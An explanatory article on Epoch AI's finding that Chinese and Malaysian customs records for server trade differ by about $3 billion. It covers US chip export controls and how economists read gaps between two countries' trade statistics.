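# Epoch AI's trade-data evidence of AI chip smuggling to China through Malaysia

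## AI servers, export controls and Malaysia's place in the trade

In late 2026 the research institute Epoch AI reported that Chinese and Malaysian customs records disagree about the computer server trade between the two countries. Across 2024 and 2025, China recorded about $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded about $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz judged this pattern consistent with more than $3 billion of AI chips smuggled into China.

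Epoch AI is a nonprofit research organisation that gathers data on trends in AI and publishes most of its work. It depends on donors, and it lists $22.7 million in general support from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving in October 2026.

### The chips and the machines they travel in

Most advanced AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform very large numbers of simple calculations at once. The US company Nvidia designs the GPUs discussed here, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. Companies such as Supermicro, Dell and Asus then build them into AI servers, which are computers with several AI chips (commonly eight), ordinary processors, memory and fast links between the chips. Most advanced chips cross borders inside these servers, so a search for smuggled chips can start from trade figures for servers.

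An AI server is compact and very expensive. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), an earlier estimate of chip smuggling based on indictments and press investigations, lists two cases in which the manufacturer's price works out to about $25,000 per H100 chip. At that price, the eight chips in one server cost about $200,000, before any black-market mark-up.

Five Nvidia chips recur in the evidence. They differ so much in computing power that analysts often count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100. Epoch AI bases its conversion on how many 8-bit operations (calculations on low-precision numbers) a chip can do per second.

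| Chip | Nvidia generation | Approximate speed, H100 = 1 | Lawful to sell to China in 2024–25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Ampere | 0.3 | Only with a licence, normally refused |
| H100 | Hopper | 1 | Only with a licence, normally refused |
| H200 | Hopper | 1, with more and faster memory | Only with a licence, normally refused |
| H20 | Hopper, cut down for China | 0.15 | Yes until April 2025, and again with US approval from July 2025 |
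| B200 | Blackwell | 2.5 | Only with a licence, normally refused |

### What US law allowed, and when

Until autumn 2022, most Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best chips. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a Financial Times report that High-Flyer, a Chinese trading firm, had acquired more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, when the A100 was the most advanced AI chip in the world. High-Flyer acquired them legally, so an A100 in a Chinese data centre is not in itself a sign of smuggling.

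On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the Commerce Department agency that writes US export rules, placed export controls on advanced AI chips and on computers that contain them. A server with eight A100s inside therefore needs a licence, just as the chips would if shipped on their own.

Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, whose slower links to other chips put them just outside the limits. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) ended that trade too by rewriting the technical thresholds, with effect from 17 November 2023. The new rule also required licences for exports to many more countries. For China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo, it set a "presumption of denial", meaning that the agency refuses a licence unless the applicant gives it strong reason not to. The same presumption applied to any company with its headquarters or ultimate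 parent in one of those places, even if it took delivery elsewhere. For the other countries on the list, the agency favoured approval.

Malaysia was not on the list, so through 2024 and 2025 a supplier could generally send H100s to a Malaysian buyer without a US licence, provided the buyer had no Chinese parent. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts that the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. US controls also apply to re-exports by foreign companies, so a Malaysian firm that lawfully received a rack of H100s would still have broken US law by sending it on to China without a licence.

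The controls made smuggling more profitable. According to Epoch AI, analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, judged in late 2023 that smuggling volumes were still fairly low but expected larger operations to follow. Press investigations in 2024 found an open resale market in China.

Nvidia designed the H20, which bears directly on the customs figures, to stay within the 2023 limits and introduced it in 2024. By the time the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on the chip in April 2025, China had imported almost $18 billion worth, by Epoch AI's count. About three months later, the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Chinese authorities then restricted H20 imports, and Epoch AI notes that sales did not resume.

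US rules shut the H20 out of China for only about three months of the two years that the customs comparison covers. The lawful H20 trade was also nearly five times as large as all the server imports China recorded from Malaysia in that time. A server full of Nvidia chips that reached China from Malaysia in October 2024, for example, may have been legal, depending on which chips it contained.

For training new models, the banned Nvidia chips were far better value than the legal H20, even with a smuggler's mark-up. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of that $18 billion of H20s equals about 220,000 H100s. This works out to roughly $80,000 per H100-equivalent, while an actual H100 cost about $25,000 at the manufacturer's price. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the H20, which kept fast memory and so ran finished models better than its computing power suggests.

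The rules changed again on 15 January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security moved the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Among other conditions, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States, and the Chinese recipient must screen its remote users (Federal Register, 2026). Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States, so a company that re-exports the same chips to China from Malaysia or any other third country still faces the presumption of denial.

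Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China under the new policy in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the shipments had stopped. She gave no reason and did not say whether they would restart. As of early December 2026, US policy still allows licensed H200 sales, but Nvidia has no current plans to make any. The new policy does not retroactively legalise H200 shipments that reached China without a licence in 2024 or 2025.

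### Selling, smuggling and renting

Chinese companies get the use of Nvidia chips in several ways, and Epoch AI's finding concerns only one of them.

Chinese companies can buy chips lawfully. Examples include the A100s that High-Flyer acquired before the controls, the H20s of 2024 and the licensed Hopper chips of 2026.

They can also buy smuggled chips, which are controlled chips physically moved into China in breach of US export-control law. This usually works by diversion. A company orders servers for a declared buyer in a country such as Malaysia, the supplier ships them, whether or not it knows about the diversion, and the servers then go to a different customer in China. The servers need not be hidden from Chinese customs because, as Epoch AI points out, selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China. An importer may therefore have good reason to mislead the supplier and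 US investigators but much less reason to mislead Chinese customs. This makes it worth looking for the servers in Chinese import figures.

Or they can rent. A Chinese company that may not buy a B200 could, until recently, pay for time on one in a data centre abroad, an arrangement known as remote access. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* treats this as the gap that a new US rule of November 2026 addresses. In 2024 and 2025 US law generally permitted it, according to Epoch AI, as long as the parties respected end-use restrictions and checked customers against sanctions lists. (Morrison Foerster's lawyers note that the November rule includes "contestable assertions" about the legal status of some of these past arrangements, so the point is not wholly settled.)

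The best-known example comes from Malaysia. In June 2025 Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia in March with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia servers there and take the finished models home. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was verifying the story. The servers in that story stayed in Malaysia, so they would not add to China's server imports or Malaysia's server exports. Remote access, on any scale, therefore cannot explain the disagreement Epoch AI found in the trade data.

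To a supplier, though, renting and smuggling can look the same at first. In both cases, a company with Chinese customers orders thousands of chips for a Malaysian data centre. The company is selling remote access if the servers stay there and customers log in from China, but it is smuggling if the servers go to China. The supplier can tell the difference only by inspecting the data centre or checking where the servers are running.

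### Why Malaysia

Malaysia's electronics factories assemble servers as well as chips, so some Malaysian servers would reach China even if nobody broke any rules. Malaysia itself recorded $0.6 billion of this trade, so some of it was declared openly. That figure is little guide to how many of the servers held AI chips, since many servers contain none.

The data-centre industry is newer and has grown very fast. Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, puts the country's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts and reports an industry estimate that about half of it serves the Chinese market. Malaysia does not require data centres to disclose their end users, so there is no official figure to check this estimate against. Nvidia does require its cloud partners to collect some information about customers and to limit Chinese business to 49% of the services they offer.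 Investment in the sector rose from RM1.25 billion in 2021, or 0.4% of all government-approved investment, to RM95.8 billion in the first half of 2026 alone, or 43.9%.

Those buildings need servers, and many of the servers come from Taiwan. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia rose from $3.4 million in March 2023 to $402 million in March 2024 and $1.87 billion in March 2025, according to Taiwanese trade administration figures reported by Tom's Hardware. Buyers had reason to stock up before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect that May, which could explain the last jump. The category also covers more than AI servers. Still, the whole gap between Chinese and Malaysian customs figures over two years, about $3.2 billion, is less than two months of Taiwanese deliveries at the March 2025 rate. Enough servers were clearly entering Malaysia for a few billion dollars' worth to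 leave again, but the export figures don't show that they did.

Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips, and it had no special requirement for exporting them until July 2025, when the government introduced a permit for US-made AI chips leaving the country. Before that, in March 2025, the trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, told the Financial Times that the US had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips that arrived. According to Fortune (2025), which reported the interview, US officials wanted to be sure that the servers reached the intended data centres and did not "suddenly move to another ship". Zafrul had formed a task force with the digital minister to tighten the rules.

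## What Epoch AI found in the customs figures

When one country exports goods to another, both customs agencies should record the same trade. Statisticians call these paired records mirror statistics. Juniewicz calculated the mirror gap for servers by subtracting the value Malaysia recorded as exports to China from the value China recorded as imports from Malaysia. The gap would be close to zero if both countries had recorded the same servers in the same way.

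Juniewicz, a researcher at Epoch AI, also works on the growth of the world's AI computing capacity (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*, the institute's newsletter). The customs analysis was public by 8 October 2026, when Stewart (2026) summarised it in *The Epoch Brief*. Gigazine, a Japanese news site, reported the figures on 29 October. The analysis was therefore not a response to the US remote-access rule, which came in November.

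### The size of the gap

Epoch's own page labels the figures "2024–25", but Stewart dates them more narrowly, from April 2024 to June 2025. The Chinese total for those fifteen months is nearer $3.75 billion before rounding, which gives:

mirror gap = $3.75 billion − $0.60 billion = $3.15 billion

Malaysia recorded roughly one-sixth of the value that China did. Epoch's description of the gap as "more than $3 billion" holds even allowing for rounding. If Malaysia's true total was $0.65 billion, the most that would round to $0.6 billion, the gap would still be $3.1 billion.

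The Chinese figure averages about $250 million a month and the Malaysian one about $40 million. So by China's account, servers worth some $210 million a month were arriving from Malaysia without appearing in Malaysia's figures for server exports to China. The totals don't show whether Malaysia recorded these servers under another destination, as another kind of good, or not at all.

The comparison can only detect servers declared to Chinese customs, because servers hidden from both agencies would not add to the gap. The method therefore depends on the earlier point that importers have little reason to mislead Chinese customs.

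### Which goods count as servers

Customs agencies have no category for AI servers. They sort goods by HS code, a numbering system that most of the world's customs agencies share and that predates the AI trade. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia classifies its AI servers under 8471.50 and its accelerators and graphics cards, as computer parts, under 8473.30. Ordinary servers can also fall under 8471.50, and the wider heading 8471 includes laptops. Tom's Hardware warned that HS codes alone cannot separate AI servers from cheap laptops in Taiwan's export figures.

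Epoch calls the goods "servers" in its summary and newsletter but gives no HS code in either, so it is unclear which products Juniewicz counted. Counting only 8471.50 would leave out chips shipped on their own as parts, while counting everything under 8471 would include laptops and other equipment unrelated to AI.

The prices strongly suggest that most of the Chinese imports were AI servers. Stewart reports that the imports were priced at $80,000 to $150,000 per unit, and calls these AI server prices. No laptop costs that much, and an ordinary server usually costs far less. At those prices, China's $3.75 billion would have bought between 25,000 and 47,000 machines.

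It is harder to tell from the price which AI servers were imported. The eight chips in an H100 server alone cost about $200,000, well above the top of Epoch's range. The average could be lower because the imports included cheaper machines. For example, one AI server at $200,000 and one ordinary server at $20,000 average $110,000. Importers could also have declared less than the servers were worth.

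Or some of the servers could have held the weaker H20. The figures given earlier for China's lawful H20 imports imply roughly 1.5 million chips at about $12,000 each, so eight of them cost just under $100,000. This falls inside Epoch's range, and the H20 needed no US licence for the first twelve months of the fifteen. The unit price is good evidence that China was importing AI servers from Malaysia, but it does not show that US law banned them. (Nor does it show that any H20 servers took this route.)

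### When the gap was open

The period Epoch analysed begins in April 2024, about five months after the tighter US rules took effect and just after the first big jump in Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia. This timing fits smugglers responding to the controls by sending servers to Malaysia once the US had closed the direct route, and then moving some of them on to China. It also fits ordinary growth in Malaysia's data-centre and server industries, since more trade of any kind leaves more room for customs agencies' figures to differ.

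The period covered ends in June 2025, just before Malaysia introduced an export permit for AI chips. The rule took effect on 14 July and requires at least 30 days' notice before shipping, according to Bloomberg's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025).

The newsletter gives only a single total for the fifteen months, so it does not show when the gap peaked. The average of $210 million a month could equally reflect a steady gap or a few very large months with little in between. A short burst would suggest one or two large operations or one large error in the records, while a steady gap would suggest an ongoing trade or a consistent difference in how the two agencies record shipments.

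Epoch dates its totals in two ways, which leaves it unclear what happened after June 2025. Its page gives $3.8 billion and $0.6 billion for "2024–25", while the newsletter gives the same totals for April 2024 to June 2025. If "2024–25" means both full calendar years, the other nine months added too little to change the rounded totals. China's recorded imports in those months would then have been at most about $0.1 billion, or $11 million a month, compared with $250 million a month from April 2024 to June 2025. On this reading, the trade collapsed at about the time Malaysia introduced its permit, and the gap narrowed with it. But "2024–25" may just be a loose label for the fifteen months, in which case the totals don't cover the second half of 2025.

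If Juniewicz chose the window because that was when the two records diverged, its start and end dates describe the gap but are not independent evidence of its cause. This would not affect the size of the gap.

### From dollars to chips

According to Gigazine, Epoch put the gap at the equivalent of about 150,000 H100s. Those chips would have about fifty times the computing power of the 10,000 A100s that High-Flyer bought before the controls.

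Dividing the $3.15 billion gap by 150,000 chips gives $21,000 per H100, below the manufacturer's price of about $25,000. At $25,000 per chip, the gap would correspond to 126,000 chips.

Some of the servers may have held newer chips, which could explain why Epoch AI's figure of $21,000 per H100-equivalent is below the $25,000 for H100s alone. Nvidia's B200 costs more than an H100 but gives more computing power per dollar. In its earlier estimate of smuggling, Epoch calculates that the $2.5 billion of servers in a US case against Supermicro employees held about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, with the power of about 141,000 H100s, or about $17,700 per H100-equivalent. The $21,000 falls between $17,700 and $25,000, which would fit a mix of older and newer chips, but Epoch may equally have used a lower price for H100s.

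However, Epoch AI lists two black-market deals, about 2,000 chips for $103 million and 2,400 for $120 million, that put the price inside China at around $50,000 per chip. If importers declared what the final buyers paid, the same gap would represent far fewer chips.

| Price assumed | Cost per H100 or H100-equivalent | What $3.15 billion would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro case, half B200s | $17,700 | 178,000 |
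| Implied by Epoch's conversion | $21,000 | 150,000 |
| H100s at the manufacturer's price | $25,000 | 126,000 |
| Black-market price in China | $50,000 | 63,000 |

Estimating the number of chips from the number of machines gives a higher figure than Epoch's 150,000. At $80,000 to $150,000 per machine, $3.15 billion would buy 21,000 to 39,000 machines, which would contain 168,000 to 315,000 chips at eight chips each. Epoch therefore cannot simply have treated every machine in the gap as an eight-chip server at the recorded prices. The dollar figure is fairly firm because it comes from customs records, but the chip figure depends on an assumed price and type of chip, and a reasonable person could halve or double it.

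All these calculations also assume that the whole gap consists of AI servers. Any part that comes from ordinary servers or differences in bookkeeping would have to be subtracted first.

### What "consistent with" claims

The title of Epoch's analysis describes the trade data as "consistent with" more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. In the newsletter, Stewart uses the stronger word "suggesting" in the opening list of contents, then returns to "consistent with" in the body and adds that the figures do "not prove diversion". Stewart also likens the pattern to "established cases" of chip smuggling, linking to an August 2025 Al Jazeera report on US charges against Chinese nationals accused of illegally shipping Nvidia chips. "Established" is a little strong here, since charges are only accusations.

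"Consistent with" is a modest claim. It means that if people had smuggled AI servers from Malaysia to China, the customs records would look roughly as they do. China would record expensive servers arriving from Malaysia. Malaysia would record much less in exports to China, because an exporter who has told the supplier that the servers are staying in Malaysia has good reason not to declare them as bound for China. The records match both predictions. If China had recorded only $0.7 billion of imports, or if the machines had cost $5,000 each, the smuggling explanation would have been much weaker.

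What the phrase leaves open is how often the same pattern appears without smuggling. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why this matters:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the pattern if there was smuggling ÷ chance of the pattern if there was not)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that smuggling on this scale would produce such a gap 90% of the time. If lawful trade and ordinary record-keeping would produce one 10% of the time, seeing the gap multiplies the odds of smuggling by nine. If they would produce one 60% of the time, it multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Calling the gap "consistent with" smuggling means that smuggling would be likely to produce it. The strength of the evidence depends just as much on how likely the gap would be without smuggling, and estimating that requires knowing how often two countries' records of the same trade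 disagree this badly for innocent reasons.

Even if smugglers did use Malaysia, the $3 billion gap may not equal the value of the chips they moved. It could overstate the smuggling if lawful servers make up part of the difference. It could also be too low, because exporters may have declared some banned chips as ordinary servers within the $0.6 billion that Malaysia recorded, and because the comparison excludes chips that reached China through other countries.

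## Why two countries record different figures for the same trade

Two countries' customs records of the same trade routinely differ, usually without anyone having broken the law. A gap's value as evidence of smuggling depends on how each agency counts goods and who had a reason to deceive it.

### Two records of one trade

The mirror gap that Juniewicz calculated for servers can be written for any product and period as:

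mirror gap = M − X

M is the importing country's figure and X is the exporting country's, so the gap is positive when the importing country records more. Some economists subtract the other way round, so you need to know their convention to interpret the sign of a gap.

Small gaps between two countries' figures are normal. *Bilateral trade asymmetries*, a study of 15 Asia-Pacific economies from 2010 to 2019, cites an older rule of thumb that a discrepancy of up to 20% is acceptable. The Malaysia–China server gap is far larger than that, so it needs an explanation, but many large gaps have ordinary explanations.

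A gap of a few billion dollars between two countries' figures is not in itself a sign of crime. Fortanier (2017), then head of trade statistics at the OECD, added up the twelve largest discrepancies in world trade, using data on nearly 100 product groups and more than 200 countries. They totaled $182 billion, or 1% of all goods traded. The average was about $15 billion, nearly five times the server gap, though the comparison is rough because Fortanier's product groups are much broader than servers.

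UN Comtrade, the United Nations database of countries' trade data, lists eight ordinary reasons why two countries may record different figures for the same trade.

### Origin, destination and consignment

Fortanier considers the choice of partner country the most important source of discrepancy. Every trade record names a partner, but the UN's guidelines give importing and exporting countries different rules for choosing it.

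The importing country should record the country of origin, which is where the goods were made according to customs rules. If several countries contributed, this is generally the last one where the goods were substantially changed. The exporting country should record the last known destination. SESRIC's *IMTS Concepts and Definitions* (2017), a set of training slides from Malaysia for a statistics centre serving Islamic countries, defines this as the final country the goods are due to reach, as far as is known when they leave. Stops or resales along the way don't change the destination recorded.

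The two rules produce matching records when a factory ships directly to a customer abroad, but often don't when the goods pass through a trader in a third country. UN Comtrade gives the example of US goods that go to Britain and then on to Germany. The German record should name the United States as the origin. The American record may name either Germany or Britain as the destination, depending on what the exporter wrote, though Britain is much more likely according to UN Comtrade. If it names Britain, German figures will show imports from the United States that American figures show as exports to Britain, even though no one misreported anything.

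UN Comtrade's *Guidelines on Analyzing and Reducing Bilateral Asymmetry* (2019) recommend that importing countries also record the country of consignment, which is roughly the country that last sent the goods after any sale or other step that changed their legal status. In the example, that would be Britain. The recommendation helps partly, but the importing country still records only the origin and the last country of consignment. If the goods had gone from the United States to Britain, then the Netherlands, then Germany, the German record would not mention Britain.

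Import records usually follow the rules for naming the partner country more closely than export records do. According to UN Comtrade, this is because an exporter may not know where the goods will end up, and because customs officers check the origin of imports with some care, since the tariff often depends on it. This is a reason to trust the importing country's choice of partner somewhat more, though a much weaker one where an importer can save money by naming the wrong origin.

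The OECD publishes a corrected set of world trade figures because re-exports through trading hubs distort the raw ones. *The re-export puzzle* (OECD, 2026) describes how OECD statisticians identify or estimate the re-exports and then assign them to the countries that produced the goods rather than to the hubs. Researchers who use the raw figures have to make a similar correction themselves.

The UN Statistical Commission's *Report on the fifty-seventh session* (2026) records that a new edition of the guidelines, IMTS 2026, was adopted that March. According to the UN Statistics Division's *Towards the new IMTS* (2025), the draft included a chapter on gaps between partners' records and encouraged countries to record the origin of goods they re-export. It also brought "legal goods moved illegally" within the scope of trade statistics, a description that would fit smuggled servers. These changes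 don't affect how countries recorded trade in 2024 and 2025, and a wider definition doesn't help statisticians find goods that nobody declares.

### Other honest differences

Countries usually value exports at the point where they leave, but value imports with freight and insurance included. This alone makes the importer's figure larger than the exporter's. Fortanier puts the average difference at about 5%, which is far too little to explain large gaps.

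Two countries may count the same goods in different years, because goods that leave in December may arrive in January. Storage in a customs warehouse can extend the delay to several months. When trade is steady, this has little effect on the annual figures, because late arrivals from the previous year offset the goods still at sea. But suppose a new trade begins in January, with $10 million of servers leaving each month and arriving one month later. By the end of December, the exporting country has recorded $120 million and the importing country $110 million, so the gap (imports minus exports) is −$10 million. Delays lower the gap when trade is growing and raise it when trade is shrinking.

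The two customs agencies may put the same goods under different HS codes. For example, one might classify a partly assembled server as a computer and the other as computer parts. This creates a gap under the first code and an opposite gap under the second, so adding the two codes together removes most of the discrepancy.

Trade statistics should exclude goods that only pass through a country on the way to a known third country. The Economic Cooperation Organization's *International Trade Statistics* (2023) notes an exception for goods that change owner after they enter the country.

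Free zones, where companies can store or process goods outside the normal customs regime, complicate the comparison. Some countries use the general trade system, which counts everything that enters or leaves their territory. Others use a special trade system. Gulf Today's *Here are some of the reasons why discrepancies in the bilateral trade* (2019) describes a version that leaves out free zones and counts only goods that clear customs. Under that version, a large, lawful export business in a free zone can be missing from the country's published exports, while the customer's country records every item.

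**Suppressed data.** Statisticians sometimes withhold figures to protect a company's business secrets, especially when only one or two companies trade in a product. They may hide the product, the partner country or both. The goods may still appear in the country's total exports, but the figure for that product and partner is zero or much too low.

### What a dishonest exporter can do

Exporters who want to hide a sale can keep it out of the records by not declaring it. They can also declare the goods but describe them falsely, for example by calling AI servers ordinary office computers. Or they can describe the goods correctly but name a false destination, which is useful if the goods may lawfully go to one country but not another. They can also understate the value.

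All four reduce the exporting country's figure for that product and partner, so they tend to make the gap positive. Importers who hide goods or understate their value make the gap negative.

Importers can also cause a positive gap through fraud that doesn't involve smuggling goods. A company that overstates the price of its imports can use the invoice to move extra money abroad, evading its government's limits on taking capital out of the country. The goods may be legal and the exporting country's record accurate.

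### One server, three countries

A hypothetical shipment shows how recording rules and false declarations combine. A factory in country A builds a server and sells it to a trader in country B for $200,000. The trader resells it to a customer in country C for $220,000. Freight and insurance cost $2,000 on each leg.

Suppose first that everyone is honest and the factory knows only about the trader. Country A records a $200,000 export to B. Country B records a $202,000 import from A and then a $220,000 re-export to C. Country C records a $222,000 import, but it follows the UN rule and names A as the partner, because the factory there made the server.

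Now compare the records in pairs:

- A and B: 202,000 − 200,000 = $2,000, the cost of freight and insurance
- B and C: 0 − 220,000 = −$220,000
- A and C: 222,000 − 0 = +$222,000

All three countries reported the trade honestly, but their records contain two gaps, each larger than the factory's price. A researcher who compared only A's and C's records would see a server arrive in C that A had apparently never sent there.

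The result for B and C changes if C records B as the partner. This could happen because C publishes its figures by country of consignment, or because the importer declares the wrong origin. Recording B could also be correct, if workers there did enough assembly for the server to count as B's product. The table covers B and C, and varies both the partner C records and what happens in B. In every case, the importer declares the server's true type and price.

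| What happens in B | Partner C names | B's server exports to C | C's server imports from B | Mirror gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest re-export | A | $220,000 | 0 | −$220,000 |
| Honest re-export | B | $220,000 | $222,000 | +$2,000 |
| Honest sale through a free zone that B's figures leave out | B | 0 | $222,000 | +$222,000 |
| Exporter names country D as the destination | A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exporter names country D as the destination | B | 0 | $222,000 | +$222,000 |
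| Exporter declares nothing | B | 0 | $222,000 | +$222,000 |
| Exporter calls the server a laptop | B | 0 | $222,000 | +$222,000 |
| Exporter declares a value of $20,000 | B | $20,000 | $222,000 | +$202,000 |

A lie does not always create a gap between the two countries' records. If the exporter names D as the destination while C correctly names A as the origin, the records of B and C agree, because neither shows a sale from B to C. An honest sale through a free zone produces the same gap as three of the lies, so the size of the gap between B and C cannot be used to tell these cases apart.

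Other records can sometimes show how the gap arose. If the exporter named D as the destination, country B's records will show a server going to D that D never received, so there should be a second gap of about −$220,000 between B and D. If the exporter called the server a laptop, B's recorded laptop exports to C will be too high by the same amount. If the exporter gave a false price but the true number of machines, the two countries' quantities will match but their values will be very different. An undeclared export leaves no matching entry in B's export figures, so without customs files or company records it is the hardest of these cases to tell apart from a free-zone sale.

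### "Missing imports" from Hong Kong

Economists have for decades used mirror gaps to study illegal trade, and the best studies are careful about the problems above. In *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (2003, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2004), Fisman and Wei looked at goods shipped from Hong Kong to mainland China in 1998.

Chinese importers paid tariffs and value-added tax that together averaged 36%, so they had good reason to understate the value of their goods to Chinese customs or declare them as something else. The exporter's declaration in Hong Kong did not affect that tax. Fisman and Wei therefore treated Hong Kong's figures as accurate and looked for what was missing from China's.

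They compared the two records for narrow products, such as four-door passenger cars, and matched each product with its Chinese tax rate. After they dropped products with missing data, inconsistent tax rates or hardly any direct exports from Hong Kong, 1,663 products remained. They then estimated this equation:

log(X) − log(M) = α + β × tax rate + error

This gap is measured in the opposite direction from the one defined above, so a larger value means more goods are missing from China's import figures. The constant α captures whatever affects the gap equally for all products. The number of interest, β, measures how quickly the gap grows as the tax rises.

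Fisman and Wei estimated β at 2.93, so each extra percentage point of tax was associated with a gap about 3% larger. If one product's tax rate were ten percentage points higher than another's, its ratio of Hong Kong's figure to China's would be about 34% higher, since e^0.293 is about 1.34. The estimate changed little when they removed the most extreme products.

Re-exports could have distorted this comparison. Hong Kong was a trading hub, and in the products studied its re-exports to China were more than five times its direct exports. China was supposed to record re-exports under the country that made the goods, but its customs officers did not always do so. For instance, some Taiwanese goods travelled with paperwork that named Hong Kong, because Taiwan did not let its companies trade directly with the mainland. These goods inflated China's figure for imports from Hong Kong. For the average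 product, China recorded more trade than Hong Kong did, the opposite of what tax evasion would produce.

The average gap was negative, so it could not be used to measure evasion. The study's result still holds because Fisman and Wei relied on the slope, which is how much the gap grows with the tax rate. China charged the same tax on a product whether it originated in Hong Kong or only passed through, so nobody could save tax by confusing the two. The confusion should therefore be no worse for highly taxed goods. It changes α and adds noise, but it should not make the gap grow with the tax rate.

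If importers were dodging taxes, they should also have labeled highly taxed goods as similar goods with lower taxes. They apparently did, because a product's gap was larger when the tax on similar products was lower. Evasion should also disappear where there was no tax to evade, and for products that were fully exempt from tariffs, the estimated effect of the tax rate was about zero. When China cut its taxes in late 1997, gaps should have shrunk more for products with bigger cuts. They did, although this estimate was less precise.

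Furniture is the clearest example of the pattern. In 1996 the most heavily taxed kinds of furniture had an average gap between the two countries' figures 64% higher than the most lightly taxed kinds in the same category. In 1997 China taxed all furniture at the same rate, and the difference fell to about 3%. Free-zone rules and shipping delays are unlikely to explain that drop.

The study provides strong evidence that, in general, higher taxes led importers to hide more value. But tax rates explain only a small part of the variation between products, so the results reveal little about any single product. The study also cannot identify individual evaders or shipments.

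In *Offshoring Tariff Evasion*, Fisman, Moustakerski and Wei (2005) asked why so many goods reached China through Hong Kong. The share of a product that took this route rose with the Chinese tariff on it, even though the detour brought no legal tax advantage. They attribute this to some trading hubs making evasion easier. Dishonest traders may therefore choose the same hubs where honest re-exports already distort the records, which makes it harder to tell how much of the gap between two countries' figures they cause.

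### Smuggled antiques

The importers lied in the Hong Kong study, but with smuggled AI chips the exporters would more likely be the ones lying. A closer precedent is therefore *The Smuggling of Art, and the Art of Smuggling* (2009), a study of antiques by the same two economists.

Many countries restrict the export of antiques and other cultural property, so a smuggler has to deceive customs in the country the object leaves. The importer has much less to fear from declaring it in the United States. Fisman and Wei compared US records of antiques imported from each country with that country's records of antiques exported to the United States. If smuggling caused the gap between the two figures, the gap should be larger for exporting countries whose officials were easier to bribe.

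The gap between the two countries' figures for antiques rose with the exporting country's level of corruption, as measured by standard surveys, and the relationship was stronger for countries rich in ancient artefacts. To check whether corrupt countries simply keep worse records, Fisman and Wei repeated the comparison with toys, which nobody needs to smuggle out of a country. Toys from the same countries showed no such pattern, so bad record-keeping in general is a poor explanation. Fisman and Wei also found similar results for antiques arriving in four other Western countries.

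Without the comparison to toys, the study would show that corrupt countries have large gaps in antiques, but not whether they have large gaps in everything.

### The South African gold that was not missing

A 2016 study published by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, shows how the method can fail. *Trade Misinvoicing in Primary Commodities in Developing Countries* compared South Africa's recorded gold exports to each country with that country's recorded gold imports from South Africa. The importing countries recorded far more. The study treated the difference as under-reporting by exporters and put it at $78.2 billion for 2000 to 2014, or 67% of South Africa's gold exports.

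Critics, including consultants working for the South African mining industry, traced most of the gap to how South Africa recorded gold. For much of the period, the country reported most of its gold exports only as a total, without listing destinations, so they were missing from the country-by-country figures that the study used. India and Germany, for example, recorded gold arriving from South Africa, but South Africa's figures listed little gold going to either country.

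The mining industry had an interest in this conclusion, but anyone could check it. If exporters had hidden two-thirds of the gold, South Africa's total gold exports should also have been far too low, and they were not. Some people may still have smuggled gold out of South Africa, but the gap was no evidence of it, since an honest industry would have produced nearly the same figures.

The size of the gap should have raised doubts about smuggling as the explanation. Smugglers would have had to hide most of a major industry's gold exports for fifteen years without the government noticing. A single bookkeeping rule can leave any amount out of the records every year with no effort from anyone.

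### Tariffs and America's imports from China

The most recent example is a growing gap between US and Chinese records, which economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York have followed. *U.S. Imports from China Have Fallen by Less Than U.S. Data Indicate* (2025), published on the bank's Liberty Street Economics blog, argued that official US figures exaggerated the fall in imports after the United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods.

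*In What Ways Has U.S. Trade with China Changed?* (Clark and Simitian, Liberty Street Economics, 2026) measures the gap by subtracting the partner's recorded exports from recorded US imports. The gap with China is negative because the United States records fewer imports from China than China records exports to the United States. It has widened greatly since the first round of tariffs in 2018, including by $25 billion in 2025.

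The United States records more imports from Vietnam, and from South-East Asia more broadly, than those countries record as exports to it, which is the reverse of its gap with China. Clark and Simitian point to tariffs. In 2025 importers paid an average of 34% on dutiable goods from China and 25% on those from South-East Asia, and about half of the trade with South-East Asia faced no duty at all. An importer could therefore save money by understating purchases from China or by claiming that Chinese goods came from Vietnam. False claims of Vietnamese origin would help to produce both the shortfall with China and the excess with Vietnam, as when country C in the invented example names B as the partner for a server that A made.

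Clark and Simitian attribute the gap "in part" to under-reporting by importers. They compare recent years with the average gap before 2018, which removes at least the effect of causes that existed before then and have stayed the same.

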